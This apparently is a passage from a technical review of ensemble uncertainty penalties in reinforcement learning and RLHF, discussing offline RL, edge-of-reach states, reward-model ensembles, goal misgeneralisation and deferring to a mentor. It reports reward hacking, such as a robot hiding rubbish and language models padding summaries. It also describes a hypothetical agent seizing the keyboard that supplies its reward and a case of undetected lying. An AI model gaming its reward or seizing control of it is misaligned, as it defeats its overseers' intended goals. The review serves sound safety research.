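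*Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) describes two remedies, an extra penalty for ending the episode and an "alive bonus" for every step that doesn't end it. In the robot example, an alive bonus of 0.3 brings the value of continuing back to 1 and leaves the crash at −1. Familiar and unfamiliar steps both receive the bonus, so the difference between them stays the same. But in a task that ends when the robot reaches a door, the bonus rewards the robot for taking longer to get there.

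MOReL has no running deductions for the robot to escape by crashing. Familiar state-action pairs keep their ordinary rewards, and only an unfamiliar pair brings the large negative reward that comes with the HALT state, which Kidambi and colleagues write as −κ. Suppose κ is 10 and the robot has a familiar route of ten steps. That route is worth 1, the crash −1 and any unfamiliar action −10, so the robot takes the familiar route. However, if no familiar route exists, the crash is still the best option at −1.

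The remedy depends on κ being large enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same construction but gives the absorbing state a reward of zero. Losing ordinary rewards deters the policy when they are positive. But if every ordinary step has a reward of −0.1, the policy does better by entering an unfamiliar state and stopping at zero than by taking ten more steps.

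### How visits remove the penalty

An online agent adds to its own data, so each visit to a state-action pair shrinks the penalty there. In the linear analysis, disagreement after N visits is 1/√(N + 1). With λ at 2, the penalty is 2 before the first visit, 1 after three visits and 0.2 after 99. Visits the agent chose and visits made through random exploration reduce the penalty equally.

A penalty for epistemic uncertainty should normally shrink as the agent repeats an action, because the agent has learned what the action is worth. This causes trouble when the agent's experience is misleading. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of causing a serious accident each time it is taken. After 50 tries, about 61% of agents will not have had an accident. Their Q-networks will tend to agree that the action is safe, and the penalty will have fallen to 14% of its original size.

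The reward may also be wrong. A cleaning robot that earns reward for visible tidiness can score highly by hiding rubbish. At first its Q-networks may disagree about the value of hiding rubbish, and the penalty discourages it. After the robot has tried it a few times, the networks' estimates converge on a high value, which is correct for the reward they learn from, so the penalty fades while the reward stays high. Disagreement measures uncertainty about the reward the agent receives, and more experience can remove that uncertainty without bringing the reward closer to what the designer wanted.

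A strong penalty can last much longer than a weak one because it keeps the agent from visiting the states where the penalty would otherwise shrink. During online training, how long it lasts therefore depends on how much the agent explores for other reasons.

### States at the edge of reach

In ordinary offline training, only the actions in the Bellman targets are unfamiliar. Methods that simulate new experience with a dynamics model also query the Q-network at new states. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that the Q-network is never trained at some of these states, and that policies tend to steer towards them.

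The problem comes from short simulations. To limit prediction errors, algorithms such as MOPO start each simulation from a recorded state and stop it after k steps, where k is often 5 or even 1. Sims and colleagues call a state "edge-of-reach" if some policy can reach it at step k but no policy can reach it earlier.

If a simulated car moves at most one metre per step and each simulation lasts k = 5 steps, the car can reach a position 4.5 metres from the nearest recorded one only on the last step. That position is the next state s′ in the transition that leads there, so the algorithm uses its estimated value in a target. But the simulation stops before the car acts from that position, so no transition begins there and nothing corrects the estimate. The car also sometimes ends a simulation 3 metres away, but in other simulations it reaches that position earlier and continues, which trains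 the position's value.

With γ at 0.99, overestimating the value of an edge-of-reach state by 100 points raises the value one step earlier by 99 points and the value four steps earlier by about 96. The policy then learns to head for the overestimated state. Collecting more simulated data doesn't help, because the new simulations stop after the same number of steps.

#### What happened with a perfect model

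The usual explanation for penalties on dynamics models is that the policy exploits the models' mistakes. If so, a perfect model should remove the need for a penalty. Sims and colleagues tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator that defines the task, while keeping the short simulations. With no uncertainty in the dynamics models, the penalties of MOPO, MOReL and a newer method, MOBILE, became zero, which made the three methods identical.

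The table gives D4RL scores for RAVL, the method Sims and colleagues propose, and for MOBILE, the best earlier method in their comparison. "Mixed" data come from all stages of a mediocre policy's training.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
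| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |
| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

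When MOBILE was given a perfect model, its score on the medium Walker2d data fell from 87.7 to 7.2. Five of the nine scores fell by more than 80%, though two of the three HalfCheetah scores hardly changed.

MOPO also failed on one Walker2d dataset as Sims and colleagues made the learned model's predictions more accurate by blending them with the true outcomes. They had tried penalty weights from 1 to 200, but a larger weight can't compensate for a penalty that is shrinking to zero.

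The size of the overestimates is further evidence against model error as the cause. Without a penalty, Q-values on one dataset rose above ten billion. With γ at 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about a hundred million per step. The average reward in the learned model was 3.96, the same as in the real simulator, and on two other datasets it was slightly lower than in the simulator.

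#### A toy world that isolates the cause

In a simpler test, the state was a point on a plane and each action moved it. Simulations again used perfect dynamics, but they started in a central square and stopped after 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. Returns rose for the first 25 rounds of training, then the policy began to move towards untried state-action pairs. After about 160 rounds it was reaching edge-of-reach states and its Q-values exploded. It ended up moving to an arbitrary spot near the edge, regardless of the reward.

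Sims and colleagues then supplied the correct values at edge-of-reach states only. This solved the problem, even though it changed the values of just 0.4% of the states encountered in training. The result is direct evidence that errors at these states caused the problem, and it shows that optimisation can turn rare errors into a complete failure. An error measure averaged over all states would have given these errors little weight.

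#### How a Q-ensemble repaired it

RAVL (reach-aware value learning) drops the penalty on the dynamics models and penalises disagreement among Q-networks instead. It trains every Q-network towards a shared target computed from the lowest of their estimates, as SAC-N does, and adds EDAC's diversity term. Ten networks were enough on every dataset except one, which needed 30.

The penalty has a different effect in RAVL than in EDAC. EDAC's recorded actions come from an old policy and its target actions from the new one, so the ensemble penalises departures from the old behaviour. In RAVL, the current policy or a recent version of it chooses the actions in the simulations, so the actions in the targets are familiar but the states at the edge are not. This leaves the policy freer to differ from the recorded behaviour. On the medium HalfCheetah data, RAVL scored 78.7 and EDAC 65.9.

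With a perfect model, RAVL scored 101.2 on the medium Walker2d data. In the toy world, RAVL's Q-networks disagreed much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL did about as well as the version with corrected values. The toy experiment is some of the best evidence that disagreement among Q-networks can keep a policy away from unfamiliar states, because it showed both that disagreement was higher at those states and that penalising it fixed the policy.

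The evidence for the mechanism is less direct on the D4RL tasks. Sims and colleagues measured how closely MOPO's penalty followed the variance among RAVL's Q-networks, rather than comparing disagreement at edge-of-reach states with disagreement at other states. They found correlations of 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. They conclude that the older penalties had worked largely by accident, since dynamics models also tend to be uncertain far from the data. These correlations only partly support that explanation.

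RAVL also needed some retuning to work with the perfect model. The weight of its diversity term rose from 10 to 100 on the medium Walker2d data and from 1 to 200 on the combined medium and expert data. A suitable setting therefore exists, but a designer whose model gradually improves might not know when to change the weight. On tasks with camera images, RAVL worked better when it also kept a penalty on the dynamics models, so the two kinds of penalty can complement each other.

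A designer with a perfect model could also simulate whole episodes. With a learned model, the designer has to weigh biased value estimates against accumulated model errors, a trade-off that *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) also describes. Ni and colleagues regard the edge-of-reach problem as separate from those errors and note that RAVL, unlike their own NEUBAY, still uses short simulations.

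### Reward models that make the same mistakes

A closely similar problem arises in language-model training. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model, which acts as the policy, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy learns to produce it, which is known as reward hacking. Several reward models can form an ensemble, just as Q-networks can.

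Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how much such ensembles help. A reward model is a language model pretrained on a large body of text and then fine-tuned on human judgements. The researchers pretrained five models from different random seeds at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. With 25 reward models per size and task, they could compare five-member ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

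The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. When summarising online posts was the task, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. Training a policy against one reward model also made the models agree less about the policy's answers.

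The scores of reward models in an ensemble can't be compared without an adjustment. The usual training objective depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score for a given question doesn't affect it. Each model can end up with a different constant, which would make the ensemble's lowest or median score meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to this objective that pushes the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

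One of their tests closely resembles the search in the derivation above. The policy writes up to 64 answers, and the ensemble picks the one with the highest score. For the largest reward models on the summarising task, a bigger reward model judged how often the chosen summary beat one from the original policy:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| A single reward model | 85.3% |
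| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

Averaging helped, especially when the members had less in common. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean added little. The plain mean was usually the best rule or close to it, although more cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward models on this task. One would expect this pattern if averaging removes much of the members' separate error and most of the remaining error is shared.

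Eisenstein and colleagues also found several kinds of reward hacking that the ensembles did not prevent. A chat assistant used lists in roughly 50% of its answers, compared with about 8% in the human data. Summaries of posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. When the reward measured factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble favoured the same changes, so disagreement among them was of little use for detecting the hacking.

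People in the training data only slightly preferred longer summaries, but the reward models extended that preference to lengths far beyond any that people had judged. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for difficult comparisons near their training data but underestimate it far from that data, where every member can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Evaluating the results has the same difficulty. The larger reward model was trained on the same human judgements as the ensemble, so Eisenstein and colleagues also used a separate language model that was not trained on those judgements. They detected more reward hacking with it than with the larger reward model, which suggests that an evaluator trained on the same data as the ensemble can miss errors that the two share.

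According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), Gleave and Irving had already found in 2022 that uncertainty from an ensemble of language reward models was only weakly related to the models' errors. Using it to choose new training examples worked no better than choosing them at random. They attributed this partly to the models' shared pretraining. The 2026 paper adds that training models with different seeds does not guarantee that they will make different errors on the answers that optimisation reaches.

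Changing the formula that combines the scores does not solve this. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several common rules from a single expression:

combined reward = −β · log(average over members of exp(−r/β))

where r is a member's reward and β is the weight of a separate term that keeps the policy close to its starting point. A very large β gives the mean and a very small one gives the minimum. In between, a rough version of the formula is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. For three members with rewards of 1, 3 and 5, the combined reward is 1.96 when β is 1. But if all three give a bad answer a reward of 5, the result is 5 whatever β is.

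### Two tests from 2026

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, adds a second source of uncertainty, disagreement among the people who judge the agent. Although the paper is motivated by language-model training, its experiments use grid worlds and simulated robots. The agent ranks actions by

μ / (1 + λ · (α·σₘ + β·σₕ))

where σₘ is the disagreement among Q-networks, σₕ is the disagreement among human judges, and α and β set their relative weights.

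Dividing by the uncertainty turns the penalty into a bonus when values are negative. If two actions both have a mean value of −10, the one with no uncertainty scores −10 and the one with a denominator of 5 scores −2, so the agent would prefer the uncertain action. Singha proves that the score falls with uncertainty only for positive values. The paper's convergence proof also concerns a different rule, in which a fixed weight multiplies the reward.

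The main test used a grid with a goal that gave a reward of 10 and three traps that gave a smaller reward but harmed the true objective. Over the last 100 episodes, an ordinary deep Q-network entered the traps about 4,290 times, while Singha's agent entered them 274 times, or 93.6% less often.

This result is much less impressive than it sounds because the "human judges" were three programs. One gave stable estimates, the second rated the traps as moderately appealing, and the third gave them highly variable rewards. They therefore disagreed most at the traps, and this disagreement showed the agent which places to avoid. Real judges might all approve of a deceptive result.

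The agent's average reward also fell from about 166 to 1.2. Singha says a low figure is expected, because the agent gives up the rewards from the traps. But an agent that did almost nothing would also avoid the traps, and a reward of 1.2 makes it doubtful that this agent often reached the goal.

Some of the reported figures conflict. Singha defines the "alignment gap" as the difference between observed and true return. For the new agent, these are 9.1 and −4.0, so the gap should be 13.1, but the paper reports 3.2. A gap of 13.1 would be an improvement of about 83% over the baseline's 77.6, not the reported 96%. The paper also gives two different counts of the new agent's trap visits, 10 and 274, for the same grid and the same number of final episodes.

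An ablation gives more direct evidence about Q-ensembles. The baseline visited traps 16.2 times. Discounting by Q-disagreement alone reduced this to 4, discounting by the judges' disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about 0. This suggests that Q-disagreement added something the judges' disagreement did not. The judges' disagreement has one advantage online, because further visits to a trap don't make the judges agree.

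Singha also reports a "verification delay", in which the agent's reward stayed low until about episode 400, then rose sharply once the Q-networks came to agree on the route to the goal. A penalty that fades with experience would be expected to produce this pattern. Training ended at episode 500, so the experiment can't show whether the penalty on the traps would eventually have faded too.

The robot experiments are harder to interpret. On Walker2d, Singha's agent stayed near a return of 110, while two standard algorithms reached about 350, and the paper treats the higher returns as a sign of exploitation. Well-trained agents earn several thousand points on this task, so a return of 350 more likely means the agent is still learning to walk.

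In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) claim that cautious offline training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model at three levels of caution, using another AI system's recorded judgements of which of two answers was better. Higher levels kept the model closer to its starting point. They then trained each version online, using the average score of three smaller reward models as the reward, and tracked its accuracy on school mathematics problems.

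| Caution level | Accumulated reward hacking | Average disagreement among reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.00 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.38 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Both measures rise with caution, but three points are very weak evidence. Three unrelated numbers would be in increasing order by chance one time in six, and the paper reports no repeated runs. Higher caution levels also came with a larger weight on a term that restrained the model during online training, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the earlier caution from those of the later restraint.

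The measure of reward hacking is also fragile. Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward-model score and the true accuracy by their starting values, then subtract the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. A starting value close to zero can make the difference enormous, and in one run it reached about −3 million. The difference was negative most of the time, meaning that the score had risen less than the true accuracy, but the total includes only the positive differences.

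The proposed explanation fits the results poorly. According to it, caution makes the model's answers less varied, which leaves them in regions where the reward models are unreliable. However, the measured variety of the model's word choices was almost the same at all three levels of caution, and the paper's own proof implies that variety should increase with caution. The more cautious models' answers were also slightly closer to the reward models' training data. If a larger study found the same pattern, it would be another case of disagreement rising without the answers becoming more novel.

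Sahoo and colleagues measured disagreement but did not subtract it from the reward. Their experiment therefore tests caution about moving away from the starting model and provides no evidence on whether a disagreement penalty would have reduced the hacking.

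## Does the caution carry over to new environments?

A policy trained with a disagreement penalty can still act recklessly in a new environment. After many updates, the Q-networks mostly agree about the states they trained on, so the penalty there is small. Training doesn't teach the policy what to do in kinds of states that never came up, so in those states it extrapolates like any other network.

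To respond to novelty after training, the agent has to keep the whole ensemble and compute the penalty in each new state, as Kahn and colleagues' collision-avoiding robot did. It also needs an action that is still safe and familiar there. Suppose a warehouse robot enters a building unlike any in its training. Its Q-networks give average values of 10 for driving forward and 9 for turning left, each with a standard deviation of 4. With λ at 3, the lower confidence bounds are −2 and −3, so the robot drives forward, just as it would without a penalty. If it can also hand control to a person, and the average value for that is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 1.7 and the robot hands over control.

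Waiting may not be enough. If the robot waits one step without reward and then drives forward, the value of waiting is γ times the value of driving forward. With γ at 0.99, the mean is 9.9, the standard deviation is 3.96 and the bound is −1.98, almost the same as the bound for driving forward immediately. The networks have to agree about everything that follows the safe action. This is easiest if that action ends the episode.

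### Averaging Q-networks in unseen levels

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, studied agents that meet every type of danger in training and must then avoid the same dangers in new layouts. Their grid worlds were five cells by five and had one lava cell and one goal. The agent gained a point for reaching the goal and lost one for stepping on the lava, and either ended the episode. They counted stepping on the lava as a catastrophe and running out of time, after fifty steps, as an acceptable failure. The agent saw the whole map in one version, while in a harder one it saw only the cells around it and uncovered the rest as it moved.

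An agent using a standard deep Q-network still walked into lava in unseen grids after training on 1,000 others. Kenton and colleagues then trained nine Q-networks from different starting weights and had the agent take the action with the highest average value. This reduced catastrophes significantly, even with very few training grids. In one example, one of the nine networks gave the highest value to stepping onto the lava, but averaging in the other eight led the agent to take a different action.

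A separate classifier that blocked actions likely to lead straight into lava also reduced catastrophes. But with more than 100 training grids, the agent with the classifier solved fewer grids than the standard agent, possibly because the classifier blocked too many harmless moves.

The ensembles in this study averaged their members' estimates and never subtracted the variance or standard deviation, so the grid-world result is evidence that averaging cancels errors the members don't share. It does not show that penalising disagreement makes an agent safer in a new environment.

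Averaging helped much less in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin at the right-hand end of each level. Kenton and colleagues removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They combined the five policies by majority vote or by averaging their outputs. Neither was clearly safer than a single agent, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a wrong move in the grids leads to lava at once, whereas in CoinRun the character jumps, cannot change course in the air and lands in the lava several steps later.

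Disagreement was still useful as a warning. Each of the five agents also estimated the value of the current state, and Kenton and colleagues tried to predict catastrophes from

U = α · μ + β · σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the five estimates, and α and β are weights. They tested the prediction on 1,000 unseen levels. For agents trained on 10 levels, including σ improved the prediction of a catastrophe on the next step. It helped less when the prediction covered the next ten steps, and less for agents trained on more levels.

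In this game, a warning one step ahead comes too late. If the character is already in the air above the lava, neither the agent nor a person who takes over the same controls can save it. The agent would need the warning before the jump, but disagreement among the Q-networks added less over that longer range.

### When an ensemble discovers a safe action

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing a penalty in a new environment. Its networks predict rewards instead of Q-values, but in most of its tasks an episode lasts a single step, so the two are the same. The agent sees a handwritten digit and has eleven possible actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 point if correct and nothing otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. Mohammedalamen and colleagues think of it as asking for help, but the agent isn't given that description. After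 training, they showed the agent pictures of clothing and handwritten letters.

An agent that relies on a single network almost never asks for help with these pictures, because it only has to rate one of its ten possible guesses above 0.25. The cautious agent uses a method called k-of-N. Each round, this method draws N networks from the ensemble, picks the k that predict the lowest reward for the current policy, and improves the policy's predicted reward under those k.

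Using the lowest of 20 estimates (k = 1, N = 20) resembles a disagreement penalty, because the lowest is expected to be about 1.9 standard deviations below the mean. If the input is a picture of a boot and the networks' reward estimates for answering "seven" average 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.4, the lowest estimate is about 0.05, so asking for help is better.

The table shows how often the agent asked for help.

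| Pictures | Single network | 1-of-20, one policy for the whole collection | 1-of-20, a separate policy for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | about 2% | 29% | 89% |
| Letters | about 1% | 6% | 68% |
| New digits | almost never | almost never | 2% |

The cautious agent still named 96% to 99% of new digits correctly. The letters it did not ask for help with usually resembled digits, as o and s do. The two 1-of-20 columns differ because a network that gives a low estimate for one boot may give a high estimate for the next. When the algorithm computes one policy for the whole collection, it uses the networks with the lowest average estimates, but when it computes a separate policy for each picture, it uses the networks with the lowest estimates for that picture. The agent was much more cautious with separate policies.

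The networks agreed about the help action because its reward never varied. Training shrank the weights that could have made its predicted reward depend on the picture, so the prediction stayed near 0.25 for boots as well as digits. Mohammedalamen and colleagues tested whether the caution depended on this agreement by adding a little noise to the rewards and training on 1% of the digits. The cautious policies then asked for help no more often than the others. With 10% of the digits, the caution returned and was stronger than with the full set.

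In another task, no action was safe on every picture. Naming digit a earned a + 1 points if correct and lost (a + 2)/9 points if wrong. On a picture that could equally be any digit, each answer has an expected reward of −0.1, but "nine" wins 10 or loses 1.22, while "zero" wins 1 or loses 0.22. On pictures of clothing, the cautious policies shifted towards naming low digits. When Mohammedalamen and colleagues added a help action that was rewarded only if the picture contained a signal that help was available, the cautious policies used it often when the signal was present and never otherwise.

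In the last task, the agent drove a car along a two-lane road in a small grid world and lost points for hitting obstacles. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches during training, but also on the road in the new environment. Ordinary policies almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious ones drove slower, hit fewer obstacles and hit them at lower speeds, because some networks had extended the penalty for collisions in the ditches to the road.

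These experiments show that disagreement can produce sensible caution in new situations without anyone specifying the safe action in advance. They also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The ensemble had 2,000 networks, and the algorithm worked out a policy for the new environment before acting in it, with exact knowledge of how each action would change the state. Mohammedalamen and colleagues call this last assumption strong and say most applications would have to relax it.

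### Speed limits that rise as the networks agree

Driving slowly can be a safe action for a vehicle. Stachowicz and Levine (2024) used this in *RACER* to train a tenth-scale rally car outdoors. Each network in their ensemble predicts a distribution of returns instead of one value. The algorithm pools these distributions, and the policy maximises the average of the worst outcomes in the pool, called the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

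Suppose four out of five networks predict a guaranteed return of 100, and the fifth predicts an even chance of 100 or of a crash worth 0. Pooling the five predictions gives a crash a probability of 10%. The mean return is 90, but the average over the worst 10% of outcomes, a measure known as CVaR, is 0. The five networks' means have a standard deviation of 20, so an agent that subtracts λ times this disagreement from the mean would need a λ of 4.5 to reach 0. Stachowicz and Levine found a similar case in simulation, where only one network predicted a rollover and CVaR fell sharply while the mean barely moved.

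CVaR also penalises ordinary chance, so RACER penalises more than epistemic uncertainty. If all five networks agreed on a 10% risk of crashing, the result would again be 0, however much data supported that estimate.

The car starts with a low speed limit, and the algorithm raises the limit as long as CVaR favours going faster. On the real car, RACER had two failures during training, compared with four for soft actor-critic. None of RACER's failures happened above 2 metres per second, compared with two for the other car, and its final speed was higher, at 3.32 metres per second against 2.92. Counts this small could easily differ by chance. The simulations give better evidence, with failures over 250,000 steps averaged across five runs:

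| Simulated task | Soft actor-critic | RACER without epistemic uncertainty | RACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on flat ground | 287 | 122 | 69 |
| Driving on bumpy ground | 363 | 165 | 100 |
| HalfCheetah, staying upright | 152 | 23 | 11 |

Including epistemic uncertainty reduced failures by about 40% in both driving tasks without making the final policy slower. On HalfCheetah, the runs varied too much to be sure of the difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of penalising disagreement, because RACER's treatment of epistemic uncertainty also includes a training term that spreads out the predicted returns for actions beyond the limit.

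All these failures happened during training, in the training environment. The results therefore concern caution in unfamiliar states within that environment, and Stachowicz and Levine did not test a trained policy in a new one. The speed limit might even be a hazard there. The algorithm adjusts it using recorded states, so a car that had reached a high limit on dry grass would presumably start with the same limit on ice.

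### When every member learns the same wrong goal

A safe action helps only if the networks disagree when something is wrong. They may not disagree in cases of goal misgeneralisation, which Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one. In their version of CoinRun, the coin was always beside the wall at the right-hand end during training. When they moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. In a related maze task, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues report that this kind of behaviour was consistent across training runs with different random seeds.

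A simple model shows what this does to a disagreement penalty. Suppose each Q-network gives a share w of the reward to touching the coin and the rest to reaching the wall:

Q = 10 · [w · coin + (1 − w) · wall]

where "coin" and "wall" are 1 if the agent gets there and 0 if it doesn't. In training both are always 1 together, so every network outputs 10 whatever its w, and no amount of data from those levels can change w. In a new level, the agent has to choose between a route to the coin and a route to the wall. With ten networks, their estimates are:

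| Networks with w = 0 | Networks with w = 1 | Value of the wall: mean, standard deviation | Value of the coin: mean, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 9, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

If the agent can also ask for help, and doing so is reliably worth 2, the ensemble in the top row goes to the wall at any λ. With one dissenting network, the agent asks for help once λ exceeds about 2.3, and with an even split, once it exceeds 0.6. The penalty never makes the agent prefer the coin in these cases, because disagreement can show that the goal is in doubt but not what the goal is.

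Whether the caution carries over then depends on whether separately trained networks learn different goals. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) come closest to testing this in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, although they studied policies individually rather than in combination. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, changing only the random seed, which determined both the starting weights and the training levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem. When the line was green, many preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem.

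Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute most of this to how images store colour. Yellow combines the red and green channels, and an agent can learn to detect the line using either one. An ensemble of such agents would mostly agree in the test with the red line and disagree in the test with the green one, even though its training was the same for both tests. A designer could hardly have predicted which new object would cause disagreement.

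Some goals were very rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ten agents drawn at random from the 512 would include that one about 2% of the time, and a hundred would about 20% of the time. If the intended goal is this rare among trained networks, an ensemble of ordinary size will usually not include a network that learned it.

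Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, deliberately looked for different goals that fitted the same training data. Their agent collected unlabelled images from 50 levels with moved coins, and an algorithm used them to construct two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A policy that kept moving right got the coin in 55.5% of test levels, and a normally trained agent got it in 59.1%. Maximising the average of the two rewards raised this to 65.4%, and letting a person choose between them raised it to 71.7%.

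Averaging can work here because one route can often serve both goals, but it would be less useful if the goals conflicted. Armstrong and colleagues' best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, although they describe the result as solving the CoinRun challenge. The algorithm belongs to the company Aligned AI, which makes independent checks harder. The experiment suggests that a designer who wants members to differ about goals may have to use data from the new environment to build that difference in.

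Changing the training levels addresses the cause of the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of levels greatly improved behaviour in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere. In the simple model, even a few levels where the coin is away from the wall give the networks data about w. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found in grid worlds that choosing training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, protected agents better than choosing levels at random. All of these methods still need training levels in which reaching one goal doesn't guarantee reaching the other.

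### The case for asking for help

An agent that only avoids unfamiliar actions misses any reward they might have brought and learns nothing about them. Asking for help can avoid both problems, because a person who knows the situation acts well in it and the agent sees the result. A disagreement penalty also works only if the agent has a familiar, safe action to choose instead, and asking for help is one.

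Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, give the idea its strongest theoretical form. Their agent considers a countable set of world-models, each of which predicts observations and rewards from everything that has happened so far. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule and then makes each decision as follows:

1. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a number β.
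2. It finds the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models.
3. It draws one world-model and one model of its mentor, with chances equal to their current probabilities, and calculates what the mentor would earn.
4. If that figure exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the action. The mentor also chooses if the worst-case value is zero.

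Suppose β is 0.95 and the four most probable models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 11% and 4%. The agent keeps the first three. Under these models, a new plan is worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and a familiar plan is worth 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent prefers the familiar plan because its worst case is 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the new plan. If the agent then calculates that the mentor would earn 0.8, and the margin is spread evenly between 0 and 2, it defers with a probability of 15%.

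Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring falls to zero. Their main safety result is that, for any event below a chosen level of complexity, the designer can set β so high that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause that event. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it.

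For example, an agent might consider both the true world-model and a variant that makes identical predictions until some event E occurs, after which every reward is zero. As long as E has never happened, both models fit the history equally well, so their relative probability stays the same. If the variant starts out a thousand times less probable than the true model and all other models drop out, the agent keeps it in the set when β is above about 0.999. Any plan that causes E then has a very bad worst case. Variants with more complicated events are usually less probable, so keeping them in the set takes a higher β.

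A Q-ensemble offers no such protection, because nothing in its training ensures that any member predicts disaster from an event absent from the data. Cohen and Hutter's agent considers every model in its set that remains sufficiently probable, whereas an ensemble contains only the few networks its random seeds produced.

Cohen also explained the agent informally in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, on the AI Alignment Forum (michaelcohen, 2020). Suppose an agent can explain its reward in two ways, either by how satisfied its operators are or by which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent that acts on the second explanation might seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that keeps both expects a low reward for seizing it, because under the first explanation its operators would be unhappy, so it is better off satisfying them.

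The exact agent would need far too much computation to build, so michaelcohen suggests replacing the minimum over all models with an adversary. The adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but predicts a bad outcome for the agent's plan. A policy could then train inside that model, where it would try new plans and see their worst plausible results before acting on them. This would teach it to respond to events absent from the real data, which an ordinary penalty during training cannot do.

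Suppose, for example, that the data contain many lies, all of which were punished. The data then fit both a model in which every lie is punished and one in which only detected lies are. The adversary can choose the harsher model, so a lie that nobody could detect looks as bad to the agent as any other. A designer could also limit the pessimism to one such question and let the agent judge everything else by its average result, which would leave it freer to act.

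The proposal has serious weaknesses. The theorems assume that one of the agent's models is exactly right. They cover only events that have not happened before, so once a mentor has caused a disaster, they no longer rule out the agent repeating it. michaelcohen questions how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for confidence in its safety, and fears that practical approximations might lose the guarantees. In a comment on the post, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah similarly questions whether any method that uses no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

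Even deciding when to ask for help proved difficult in a practical test. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained one agent on CoinRun levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then ran it on 1,000 levels where the coin could be anywhere. The mentor was an expert agent trained on levels of the second kind. In one set of tests, the first agent asked for help when its policy did not clearly favour one action.

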